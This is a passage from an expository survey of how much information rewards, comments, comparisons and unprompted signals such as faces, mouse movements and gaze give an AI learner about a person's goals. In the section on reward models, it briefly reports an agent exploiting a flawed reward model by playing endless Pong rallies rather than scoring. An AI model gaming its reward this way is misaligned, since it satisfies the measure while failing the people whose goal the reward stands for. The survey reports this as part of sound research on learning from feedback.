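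The verifier is the most demanding of these assumptions. It requires the agent to understand what a comment implies about the person's goal, whereas the meaning of a button press is fixed in advance. A language model can act as the verifier, and Xu and colleagues show that small errors in its judgements weaken their guarantee only gradually. But nobody can calculate the transfer eluder dimension for a language model reading real comments, so the measure is useful for analysis but doesn't predict how many comments a person must write. It also counts a comment and a key press as one piece of feedback each, although a comment takes longer to produce.

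A high dimension also does not prove that a problem is hard. Suppose the person names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards for the others. Hypotheses can disagree about those rewards indefinitely, so the dimension can be infinite, yet the agent only has to do as it was told. The dimension reflects how hard it is to learn every reward, but the agent needs to know only one good action. Learning from reward is still slow in the million-solution example, because simple counting shows that every strategy needs at least about 500,000 attempts on average to find the solution.

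### HELiX, Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues also built HELiX (Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration), an algorithm based on these ideas. At each step it discards the hypotheses that fit the feedback poorly. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the best action under the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward. It then either receives that reward or gets feedback that gives grounds for eliminating the hypothesis.

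The guarantee concerns regret, which is the total reward the agent loses by not choosing the best action from the start. After *T* attempts, the regret is at most of the order

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log \mathcal{N})^{1/4}\,\sqrt{\dim_{TE}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here dim<sub>TE</sub> is the transfer eluder dimension, and 𝒩 is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Sixteen times as many attempts allow only eight times as much regret, so the guaranteed average loss per attempt halves. For some kinds of verifier the exponent improves from 3/4 to 1/2, the usual rate for learning from rewards.

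In practice, HELiX has to use a language model in place of most of the mathematics. The model writes several hypotheses about the situation and the best action under each, then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action scores highest under every hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest score under any single hypothesis.

Xu and colleagues tested this on two games, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. In Battleship, the agent has 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and after each shot it learns whether it hit, along with the type of ship and a map of its earlier shots. In Minesweeper, it has 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares, and each uncovered square shows how many mines lie next to it. A score hidden from the agent measured progress in both games. HELiX generally scored higher than the same model prompted to form one hypothesis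 and act on it, by a large margin in Minesweeper. It also scored higher than a version of HELiX that didn't check for an action favoured by every hypothesis.

These experiments support the search strategy, but they don't test whether comments beat rewards, because every agent received the same feedback and none had to learn from the score alone. Support for richer feedback comes instead from the proofs and the worked example. The feedback in the experiments also came from the rules of a game rather than from a person, whose remarks might be vague or mistaken. And HELiX considers several hypotheses per move while the comparison agent considers one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

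### Tasks with nothing in common

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses a version of the question of how far any channel can reduce the amount of teaching. In its setting, a group of *N* agents, made up of people and machines, has to agree about *M* tasks. Each task has a function that gives every possible situation a value between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, any two of them expect values that differ by no more than ε.

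Nayebi proves that there are cases in which any method of communication needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. The agents in the model are ideal. They reason perfectly by the rules of probability, have unlimited computing power, understand how one another's information is structured and receive every message intact. Real people are none of these things, so the same cases should be at least as hard for them. The bound also covers every channel, since it counts bits and is indifferent to whether they arrive as button presses, sentences or something that nobody has invented yet.

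*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, shows where the formula comes from. The proof uses tasks that don't overlap, so agreeing on one doesn't help with another. For each task, two agents need to exchange about log₂((1 − δ)/2ε) bits, which is about 5.6 bits when ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Adding up the tasks gives the factor *M*, and adding up the pairs of agents gives *N*².

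The *N*² may overstate the growth, because one message heard by the whole group could settle differences between many pairs at once. This matters little for the owner of a prosthetic hand, where *N* is 2. The dependence on *M* is harder to avoid. It is the same growth as in the table of unrelated preferences, where each new object added log₂ *n* bits whatever the channel.

The formula alone doesn't establish Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that developers should agree on a small set of objectives. The total grows only in proportion to *M*, and a million unrelated tasks at 5.6 bits each come to 700 kilobytes, about as much plain text as a longish novel. A machine can take that in easily. Whether a person can supply it depends on the channel, since a button carries at most one bit per press and would need at least 5.6 million presses. The total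 becomes unmanageable for both the machine and the person only if the number of separate tasks is astronomical, for instance if every possible situation needs its own objective.

A stronger bound in the same paper depends directly on the number of possible situations, *D*. It applies to a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first reconcile their starting beliefs in a particular way and no single bit changes the relative likelihood of a message by more than a fixed factor. They then need at least on the order of

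$$M N^2\,[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)]$$

bits in the worst case, where ν measures how far apart their beliefs were at the start. Thirty yes-or-no features of a situation produce about a billion combinations, so *D*ν can easily outweigh everything else. But the restriction on messages excludes any statement that flatly rules a situation out, such as "I never want the handle". Nayebi shows that agreement is always possible for ideal agents, with an algorithm whose cost also grows in proportion to *D*.

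The paper's most dramatic number is less informative. Even for two agents with one task, the estimated number of computational steps needed to make limited reasoners almost indistinguishable from ideal ones far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. But this is an upper limit for one particular algorithm, and it doesn't show whether a better one exists.

Both of Nayebi's lower bounds describe the worst case, and people's preferences are rarely that disorderly. Someone who wants a different grip for a full mug probably wants it for a full glass too. A person can state such a pattern in a sentence that covers objects the hand has never seen, much as the ordered cut-offs reduced 346 bits to 45. If there is no pattern, a demonstration or an explanation still saves the agent from searching through wrong grips, but the person has to give a new demonstration or explanation for each object.

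## The view that reward is enough for a learner that already knows a great deal

People's preferences follow patterns, which also strengthens the case for reward. A hand that had already learned how most people hold mugs, glasses and sugar packets would have little left to test with a new owner, and a few button presses might be enough to settle the rest. On this view, learning from reward is slow mostly because the learner knows too little, and the remedy is to improve the learner rather than give people a richer way to tell it what they want.

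But "reward is enough" can mean two things. One is that some reward function expresses the person's goal, so that an agent earning the highest possible reward would do what the person wants. The other is that the person can communicate the goal by giving rewards. A goal that is easy to express as a reward function can still be very slow to communicate this way. The combination lock with a million settings has a very simple reward function, 1 for the right setting and 0 for the rest, but opening it takes about 500,000 attempts on average.

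### Whether a reward function can express the goal

Richard Sutton, one of the researchers behind the face-valuing experiment, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examined this hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step, and proved that some goals have no such reward function. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, whichever direction that is.

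The same problem can arise with a prosthetic hand. Suppose its owner wants to practise two grips and asks it to pick up a cup with one and a saucer with the other, but doesn't mind which goes with which. A Markov reward gives each grip on each object a fixed amount. As with the button-only agent's weights, the two acceptable combinations add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. A reward that takes the previous grip into account solves this by giving 1 whenever the second grip differs from the first.

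Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express. But an owner with a button remembers the last grip and can reward accordingly, so this is a bigger problem for programmers who write reward functions than for people who hand out rewards.

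Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of rational choice:

- The person can compare any two prospects, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- The preferences don't go round in circles.
- Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both prospects doesn't change which one the person prefers.
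- If the person ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Someone who meets these conditions acts as if every history *h*, meaning everything that has happened so far, had a numerical utility *u*(*h*). The reward for a new step can then simply be the increase in utility it brings. Calculating that may require remembering the whole history, however. A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also meet a fifth condition, which lets the utility break up step by step:

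$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here *t*·*h* is the history *h* preceded by the step *t*, *r*(*t*) is the reward for that step, and γ(*t*) is a discount factor that may vary from step to step. When γ is 1, the condition means that a person facing a coin toss between two histories doesn't care which one an extra step comes before.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, defend the separate claim that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A kitchen robot that maximised cleanliness, for example, would have to learn to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things are and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. Their main precedent is AlphaZero, which mastered Go with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the final step. The rules of Go determined these rewards, so nobody had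 to judge the games. Silver and colleagues also accept human feedback, such as a thumbs-up, as a source of reward, and suggest that a person could judge the robot's cleanliness by occasional inspection. Their hypothesis is about which abilities such an agent would develop, and does not address how many inspections it would need.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number cannot adequately represent several objectives. Suppose three grasps score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the balanced grasp always earns 4 and one of the extreme grasps always earns at least 5, so the balanced grasp never wins, even if it's the one the owner wants. The problem here is the averaging, since a single reward equal to the lower of the two scores would favour the balanced grasp. Strict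 priorities are a harder case. An owner who would accept no extra risk of a spill for any gain in speed violates the fourth condition above, and no single number can represent that ordering in general.

Vamplew and colleagues also object that a single total reward makes an agent slow to adapt to new priorities. An agent that sees speed and safety separately can adapt almost immediately when the owner starts to care more about safety. An agent that has seen only the total doesn't know how much of it came from each, so it has to learn again from new rewards.

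Rewards can almost always express which grips the owner wants. A table with a 1 for each of those grips and a 0 for every other is enough. The owner's difficulty is filling in that table with a button, and several methods make this easier while still using reward.

### Letting a model repeat the person's judgements

An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can grade all of it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and trained a reward model on their choices. The agent practised against the model's predictions while people went on comparing new clips. The model assumes that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

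$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

where *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. If the first total is higher by 1, the person should choose clip 1 about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

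With 700 human comparisons, agents controlling simulated robots nearly matched agents that received the true reward. Agents playing Atari games had more mixed results with 5,500 comparisons. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. They typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

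As Leike and colleagues point out, this also spares the user from working out which earlier action caused a good result, because the reinforcement learning algorithm does that.

A reward model saves the owner from having to repeat the same judgement. Once it has learned that closing a fist round a full mug is bad, it can give that grip a low score a million times while the agent practises in simulation. But it can only apply the owner's judgement to cases that resemble old ones, so it can't help with a new object if the owner's preferences about it are unrelated to those the model has learned.

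A reward model can also be wrong in ways that the agent learns to exploit. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. A reward model greatly reduces the number of judgements needed, but the researchers concluded that people have to keep judging as the agent changes.

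### Choosing which attempts to have judged

The system can also save people effort by showing them only the attempts whose judgments it would learn from. Christiano and colleagues tried a simple version, in which they trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.

More recent methods do much better. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. For each request, the model writes sixteen answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each estimate how likely a person is to prefer one answer to another, and the system asks about the pair on which these estimates differ most.

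It is better to pick a pair on which the networks disagree than the pair with the most uncertain result, as one of their examples shows. Asked to classify the sentiment of a sentence, the model wrote "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A person's choice between these is close to a coin toss, so it carries nearly a full bit of information, but almost all of that information reflects a whim. The networks all predict a nearly even chance, so the system skips this pair. It gives priority to "positive" and "Neutral", where the networks' predictions differ and the person's choice would show which of them are right.

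With fewer than 20,000 choices, this system matched one that had learned from 200,000 choices between answers written before training began. Some of the gain came from updating both the language model and the reward model after every 64 choices, and the rest from picking the questions. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain in efficiency at a million choices, but they got that figure by extending two fitted curves well beyond the data. A larger model trained on real human feedback, rather than people, made the choices in the experiment. It stands in for raters in general and applies one consistent set of preferences.

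Designers still disagree about what makes a comparison worth asking for. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that some popular methods can keep collecting unhelpful comparisons for an extremely long time. Their own method asks about the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, uses past choices to find poorly explored kinds of answer that might be very good. Choosing comparisons well can bring each verdict closer to its maximum of one useful bit.

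### How few bits a pretrained model may need

If verdicts carry so little information, reward is most likely to be enough for a learner that doesn't need much. Modern language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, estimates how much information reinforcement learning adds.

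The usual algorithm, policy gradient, has the model attempt a problem. It then computes the direction in which to change the parameters to make that attempt more likely, and multiplies it by the advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for attempts at the same problem. The direction depends only on what the model did, so all the update's information about the goal comes from the advantage. An advantage that can take *B* distinguishable values carries at most log₂ *B* bits, however long the attempt was. Thinking Machines Lab counts a right-or-wrong reward as one bit per episode. If every attempt fails, the advantage is always zero and the model learns nothing.

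The experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model received at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A small change to the model should be enough to store so little information. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. For each large table of numbers in the model, a rank-1 add-on learns one column and one row and adds their product to the table. For a model with eight billion parameters, the add-on had three million, and training it worked as well as training the whole model.

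This fits the estimate but doesn't prove it, because a small add-on might suffice for reasons unrelated to how many bits the rewards carried. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* supports the broader point better with a more extreme result. A model of about the same size reached 91% on a set of school mathematics problems after training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits). That is far too little to hold a mathematics course, so the model must already have been able to do nearly all of the mathematics, and the rewards only had to bring that ability out.

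Critics draw the opposite lesson from the bit count. They argue that reinforcement learning is inefficient because a model can learn much more from text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that GPT-4 had about three bits of storage for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data, roughly what it would need to absorb everything the text could teach it. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens to gain a single bit of information. Thinking Machines Lab puts the difference at about a thousandfold per token.

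Defenders of reward can reply that some bits of information are more useful than others. Most of what a model learns by predicting text has little to do with any particular task, whereas a reward measures only success at the task. For example, when a model learns to solve equations by predicting text, it is trained as much on the exact wording of a sentence in the middle of a solution, which hardly matters, as on the step that decides the answer. This would explain why reinforcement learning often improves language models within a few hundred steps, and why training a model to imitate its own successful attempts tends to work less well, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

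The reply is persuasive, but it's an explanation after the fact and not a measurement of how many bits were useful. A few well-aimed bits are also enough only when the desired behaviour is close to what the model already does. Nobody could teach a model English from scratch this way. Developers therefore often train the model on examples of the desired kind of work before using rewards, so that some attempts succeed. The argument also assumes that the reward measures what people want, which is reasonable for a sum with a known answer but much less so for a person's taste.

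### From automatic checks to one person's wishes

In this literature, "few bits" means few for a machine. A program gave all 320,000 verdicts in the mathematics run. At four seconds each, about the pace of Christiano and colleagues' raters, one person working full time would need nine weeks to give that many. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reasoning model trained on rule-based rewards, went through 5.3 million episodes, which would take the same person nearly three years to judge.

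An owner would need far fewer verdicts if pretraining had already ruled out most of the possibilities. Pretraining on text about mugs, for example, would rule out picking one up with a pointing finger. But if half of all people pick up a mug by the handle and half around the body, even complete information about people in general would leave one bit of uncertainty about each new owner. Pretraining can't reduce the uncertainty below the real variation between people unless the model also has information about the particular owner.

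A better algorithm would not get around this. If the owner says only "right" or "wrong", the agent learns at most one bit per verdict about what the owner wants. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the limit of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients, since an agent could also learn from everything it observed along the way. But it would learn from those observations about mugs and motors, not about what the owner wants.

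A learner can get a long way on very few of these bits if people differ in only a few respects. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that each user's reward function is a weighted sum of a few basic ones:

$$r_i = \lambda_i^1\phi^1 + \lambda_i^2\phi^2 + \cdots + \lambda_i^J\phi^J$$

One basic function φ might measure how formal an answer is and another how long it is. The system learns these functions from many users' choices, so for a new user *i* it only has to learn the weights λ. Ten to twenty comparisons were enough for this, about a twenty-fifth of what the system needed when it learned each user's preferences from scratch. Choosing the questions helped a lot too, as 15 chosen comparisons did as well as more than 40 random ones.

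Most of these users were simple simulations. In one dataset, each user had two traits drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as preferring long or short answers. That makes 84 different users, so identifying one takes only 6.4 bits. Ten to twenty comparisons is therefore close to the best possible, but only for a population with 84 kinds of users.

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. After making 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), a real gain from perhaps a few minutes' effort. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also reports that a few dozen ranked pairs can adapt a reward model to an unknown user. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a personalised reward model predicted users' choices with 60% accuracy after one example of their preferences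 and 73% after three, but a fourth brought no improvement. The model may have reached the limit of what it could infer from examples, or people's choices may be too inconsistent to predict more accurately.

In one of Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, reward even did better than written instructions. Participants in an earlier project had described in writing how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time, while answers from the reward method beat them 77% of the time after five comparisons and 80% after ten. However, a language model judged the answers, and synthetic preferences supplemented the participants' own. The participants had also written their instructions in advance, and it is much easier to explain what's wrong with an answer when you are looking at it.

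None of this helps with a wish that lies outside the shared pattern. Suppose an owner has a sore wrist and wants every heavy object held from below. If no basic function measures that, no set of weights can express it, however many comparisons the owner makes. A more flexible reward model could learn the rule, but only from verdicts on one object after another. The defenders' concession therefore applies to a single person's wishes too. Reward works well for selecting among things the learner can already represent and expects, but badly for conveying something it has no reason to suspect.

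Some learners can use an owner's rewards straight away. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put a language model's earlier answers and their numerical scores back into its prompt, and its answers improved with no change to its parameters. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of learning in classification tasks, but also fundamental limits in how well the models reasoned about their errors. A learner needs that kind of reasoning to make good use of being told only that it was wrong.

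An experiment could settle whether the optimistic view holds for individual users. Before training, researchers would ask people to write down what they want, including both common and unusual wishes. The pretrained learner would then predict each person's choices, to show how many bits of information it lacks. One group would teach it only by giving verdicts on attempts it picked, while other groups could also explain, demonstrate or answer questions. The researchers would measure the minutes each person spent teaching, rather than count button presses, and test the learner on new situations. They would then repeat the experiment with increasing numbers of possible outcomes. If reward is enough, one or two dozen verdicts should still teach the unusual wishes as the number of outcomes grows. If the number of verdicts needed stays the same for common wishes but rises for unusual ones, then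 pretraining has been supplying most of the information about what people want, and people need another way to supply the rest.

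## The view that machines should read signals people give without trying

An owner with unusual wishes has to give the hand more information than a dozen verdicts contain, but may be able to give some of it without trying. People scowl at robot vacuum cleaners and scold automatic doors, even though neither machine can respond. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, argue that such reactions contain a judgement of the machine's behaviour and take no extra effort, because people produce them anyway.

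People give deliberate feedback less often than they give signals without trying. Li and colleagues found that museum visitors often pressed keys to give feedback at first, but did so much less later. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1% to 3% for the share of chatbot users who ever rate an answer. Cui and colleagues expect a machine to learn less from a minute of reactions than from a minute of teaching, but they argue that reactions take people no extra effort.

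The difficulty is grounding, which means working out what a signal indicates about the person's goal. A smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. It can come after an event or in anticipation of one, and it may be a response to something else in the room. A button avoids these problems because its designer fixes its meaning in advance. Face valuing relied on a button to learn what the user's expressions meant.

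### Grounding faces in known rewards

Cui and colleagues propose learning what reactions mean on a task where the rewards are known, then using that knowledge on other tasks. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they wanted it to do well, but nobody asked them to teach it or to use their faces. A neural network then learned to predict, from facial and head movements alone, which of the three events had just happened.

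Six of the researchers first tried this themselves, watching the recordings with the objects disguised and ranking the objects by reward. Only one did clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi used their faces to update its estimates of the rewards. It earned more than a random policy in nine sessions, and in seven its final estimates were ones that lead to the best behaviour. But three objects can be ranked in only six ways, so a whole session of reactions had to supply at most 2.6 bits of information.

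The same network also ranked eight clips of a robot sorting rubbish. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true one (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of what it had learned about faces carried over to a task it had never seen.

### Interaction-Grounded Learning

It is harder to ground a signal when the learner never sees a reward at all. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, whose opening example is a prosthetic arm, showed that this is possible under certain conditions. Each round has four steps:

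1. The learner observes a context *x*, such as a camera image of a mug.
2. It chooses an action *a*, such as a pinch.
3. The owner finds the action right or wrong. This is the reward *r*, which is 1 or 0, and the learner doesn't see it.
4. The learner observes a feedback vector *y*, a list of numbers such as the positions of points on the owner's face.

The learner has to find a good policy π and, at the same time, a decoder ψ that turns the feedback into an estimate of the hidden reward between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues assume that the feedback contains information about the reward and depends on nothing else, so the owner reacts to a correct pinch on a mug just as they would to a correct fist on a jar. They also assume that random actions are usually wrong.

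Choosing the policy and decoder with the highest decoded reward would not work, because a decoder that calls everything good always gets a perfect score. The learner instead maximises the improvement over a policy it knows to be bad, such as choosing at random. Under the second assumption, this improvement is

$$V(\pi,\psi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi)=\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi$$

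Here *V*(π, ψ) is the average decoded reward under the policy, *V*(π) is its average true reward, and Δψ is the decoder's average output after a right action minus its average output after a wrong one. The learner can estimate the left side from what it observes. For any decoder with a positive Δψ, the policy that maximises the right side has the highest true reward.

The right side is also positive when both factors are negative, which happens if the learner mistakes disapproval for approval and chooses wrong actions on purpose. The third assumption rules this out. Suppose a hand has five grips, one of which is right for each object, and the owner smiles after 80% of right grips and 10% of wrong ones.

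| Decoder | Policy | Decoded reward | Decoded reward of random grips | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smile is good | Always right | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| No smile is good | Always wrong | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Everything is good | Any | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that is always wrong can't do much better than random grips by the reversed standard, because random grips are already wrong four times in five. With only two grips, random choice is right half the time, so the first two rows both come to 0.35 and the learner can't tell approval from disapproval.

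Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The learner saw a digit and guessed which it was. It then received an image of a 1 if the guess was right or a 0 if it was wrong. Nobody told the learner what either image meant. After 60,000 guesses it identified 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a learner that saw the true reward.

Sorting the feedback images into groups would have been enough here, but not in general. If a 7 means "right" and every other digit means "wrong", the images alone don't show which digit is special. The learner has to see how its actions change the feedback.

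Learning the code takes time. In a version of the experiment where the learner acted as it learned, it began with 4,000 random guesses. Someone with a prosthetic hand would not put up with thousands of random grips, even if frowning at each one took little effort.

The second assumption also limits how much information such a signal can carry. If the feedback depends only on whether the grip was right, it can't give the learner more information than a button press would. In the five-grip example, a truthful verdict on a random grip carries 0.72 bits, while the owner's smile, or lack of one, carries about 0.28. The owner doesn't have to press a button, but the hand needs more attempts to learn.

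### When the feedback also reveals the action

An owner might look surprised whenever the hand points, whether or not pointing is right. Reactions like this break the second assumption. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) show in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* that the first method can then fail completely.

In their example, the context is a number from 1 to 10 and the learner has to name it. The feedback is the learner's own answer if it is wrong and the next number up if it is right, with 10 followed by 1. A learner that is always right gets each number equally often as feedback, and so does one that answers at random. The best policy therefore shows no improvement, whatever the decoder. But a learner that always answers 1 gets a 1 as feedback nine times in ten, against one time in ten for random answers. With a decoder that calls 1 "good", its improvement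 is 0.8, so the method prefers a policy that ignores the question. (The paper gives a slightly different decoder and a score of 0.9, which looks like a slip, but its conclusion holds.)

The repair is to learn a separate decoder for each action. Take only the episodes in which the hand made a fist. For each of these, the learner has an object and a facial expression. It looks for an estimate *f* of the reward based on the object and an estimate ψ based on the face that go up and down together, by maximising their covariance:

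$$\mathbb{E}[f\psi]-\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi]$$

If the owner's expression is different when the hand makes a fist around a cup than when it makes one around anything else, this method will detect the difference. Any surprise at the fist itself is the same in all these episodes, so it no longer misleads the learner.

Reversing both estimates leaves the covariance unchanged, so the covariance alone can't determine which expression means approval. The learner needs one more fact about each grip, for instance that a fist made at random is wrong more often than not. If the decoder labels more than half of those fists as right, the learner reverses the decoder's labels. It can then use the decoded rewards to train a policy in the usual way.

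Xie and colleagues tried both methods on simulated brain scans based on real recordings. A simulated person thought of 7, 8 or 9, the learner displayed its guess, and the feedback mixed the brain's response to seeing that number with its response to a match or mismatch. The old method was right about 33% of the time, no better than guessing. The new one was right 89% of the time with little noise in the signal and 64% with the most. They also used 271 classification datasets, where the feedback contained the action and the reward but didn't identify which was which. The new method averaged 36% accuracy on these, compared with 58% for learning from the true reward. The gap was smaller on the 83 largest datasets, at 50% compared with 58%, which again suggests that grounding needs a lot of data.

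Even the repaired method assumes that the reaction to a given action and reward doesn't depend on the context. This is often false when the context includes who is watching. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) points out that equally satisfied people use recommendation systems in different ways, and gives a method with guarantees for such feedback. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to tasks with several steps. Both results still require a person to react in some consistent way.

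### How much a real face tells

The largest test with real faces is Li and colleagues' study at a science museum in Amsterdam. There, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 used "good" and "bad" keys to train a TAMER-controlled character in a version of Super Mario, while a camera filmed them for up to 15 minutes. The researchers could use the data from 498 of them.

The researchers then used two seconds of video around each of about 207,000 key presses to train a neural network to identify which key the person had pressed. They tested it only on people whose videos it had not been trained on. Its accuracy ranged from 66% to 78%, depending on the visitors' instructions and whether they were competing. Competition alone brought it to 73%, so people's faces become easier to read when they care about the result, even if nobody asks them to perform.

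Predictions at these accuracies carry much less information than a key press. If "good" and "bad" are equally common and the network confuses them equally often, a prediction that is right with probability *q* carries 1 − *H*(*q*) bits, where *H* is the formula for the information in a verdict. At 66% that is 0.075 bits, so it takes at least 13 predictions to match one key press. At 78% it takes about four.

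Li and colleagues then replaced the recorded key presses with the network's predictions and trained the character again. For three of the four groups of visitors, the character did only slightly better than with random feedback. For the group where the predictions were 78% accurate, it scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 when it learned from the actual key presses, all weighted equally. Because the training replayed old games, the trainers couldn't react to what the retrained character did, so a character trained live might do better or worse.

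The study also made the task easier than it would be in daily life, because the key presses showed the network when the trainer was expressing a judgement. A hand with only a camera would also have to detect those moments. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a field study of reactions to a robot's mistakes, found that people also smiled and talked because of their companions, phones and passers-by, and reacted when the robot did well. Only about half of the 732 sentences they spoke were about the robot or the task.

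Differences between people also make these signals harder to read. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, detected robot errors with a neck-worn camera that filmed bystanders' faces from below. It worked especially well on people whose reactions were already in the training data. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) also reports that detection is less effective with unfamiliar users. This matters less for a prosthetic hand, which can learn from one owner over years, than for a robot in a shop.

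### Mouse movements and gaze

A computer can observe some signals, such as mouse movements, without a camera. In a June 2026 study, Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers as they read language models' answers to 1,336 questions, and used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking. For 695 of the questions, the workers saw two answers side by side and chose the better one.

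Reward models given only the text predicted these choices with about 55% accuracy. A program that was also given how far people had read and how long they had spent on each answer reached 64%. Part of this gain may be artificial, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices they later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

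The mouse data was more useful than the gaze data. Removing the mouse data cut accuracy from 64% to 61%, while removing the gaze data cut it to 63%. People have to move the mouse onto a long answer to scroll through it, so its position shows how far they have read, and they tend to read further in the answer they prefer. On short answers, the program relied more on gaze. However, reading styles varied a lot, with some people reading steadily to the end, some repeatedly turning back and others hardly reading at all.

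Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, with a method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less so. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on preferences predicted from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, while training on those predicted from text and mouse data raised it by 0.35. With gaze data as well, the gain was only 0.19, perhaps because the program had fitted noise in the webcam data.

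Oddly, the workers' own choices brought a gain of just 0.11. Chang and colleagues think this is because the predictions, unlike the choices, came with a measure of confidence, which let the training give more weight to clear preferences. If so, an unprompted signal may be most useful alongside a deliberate one, to show how firmly the person meant it.

People's gaze can reveal what they prefer and how confident they are without any deliberate effort. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people through 1,800 choices between two images. Gaze predicted the choice 68% of the time, even when the last place they looked was excluded, but this adds little when the person is about to report the choice with a key press. Gaze also predicted, with 66% accuracy, whether they felt highly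 confident, compared with 55% for always guessing that they did not. Unsure people looked back and forth more often.

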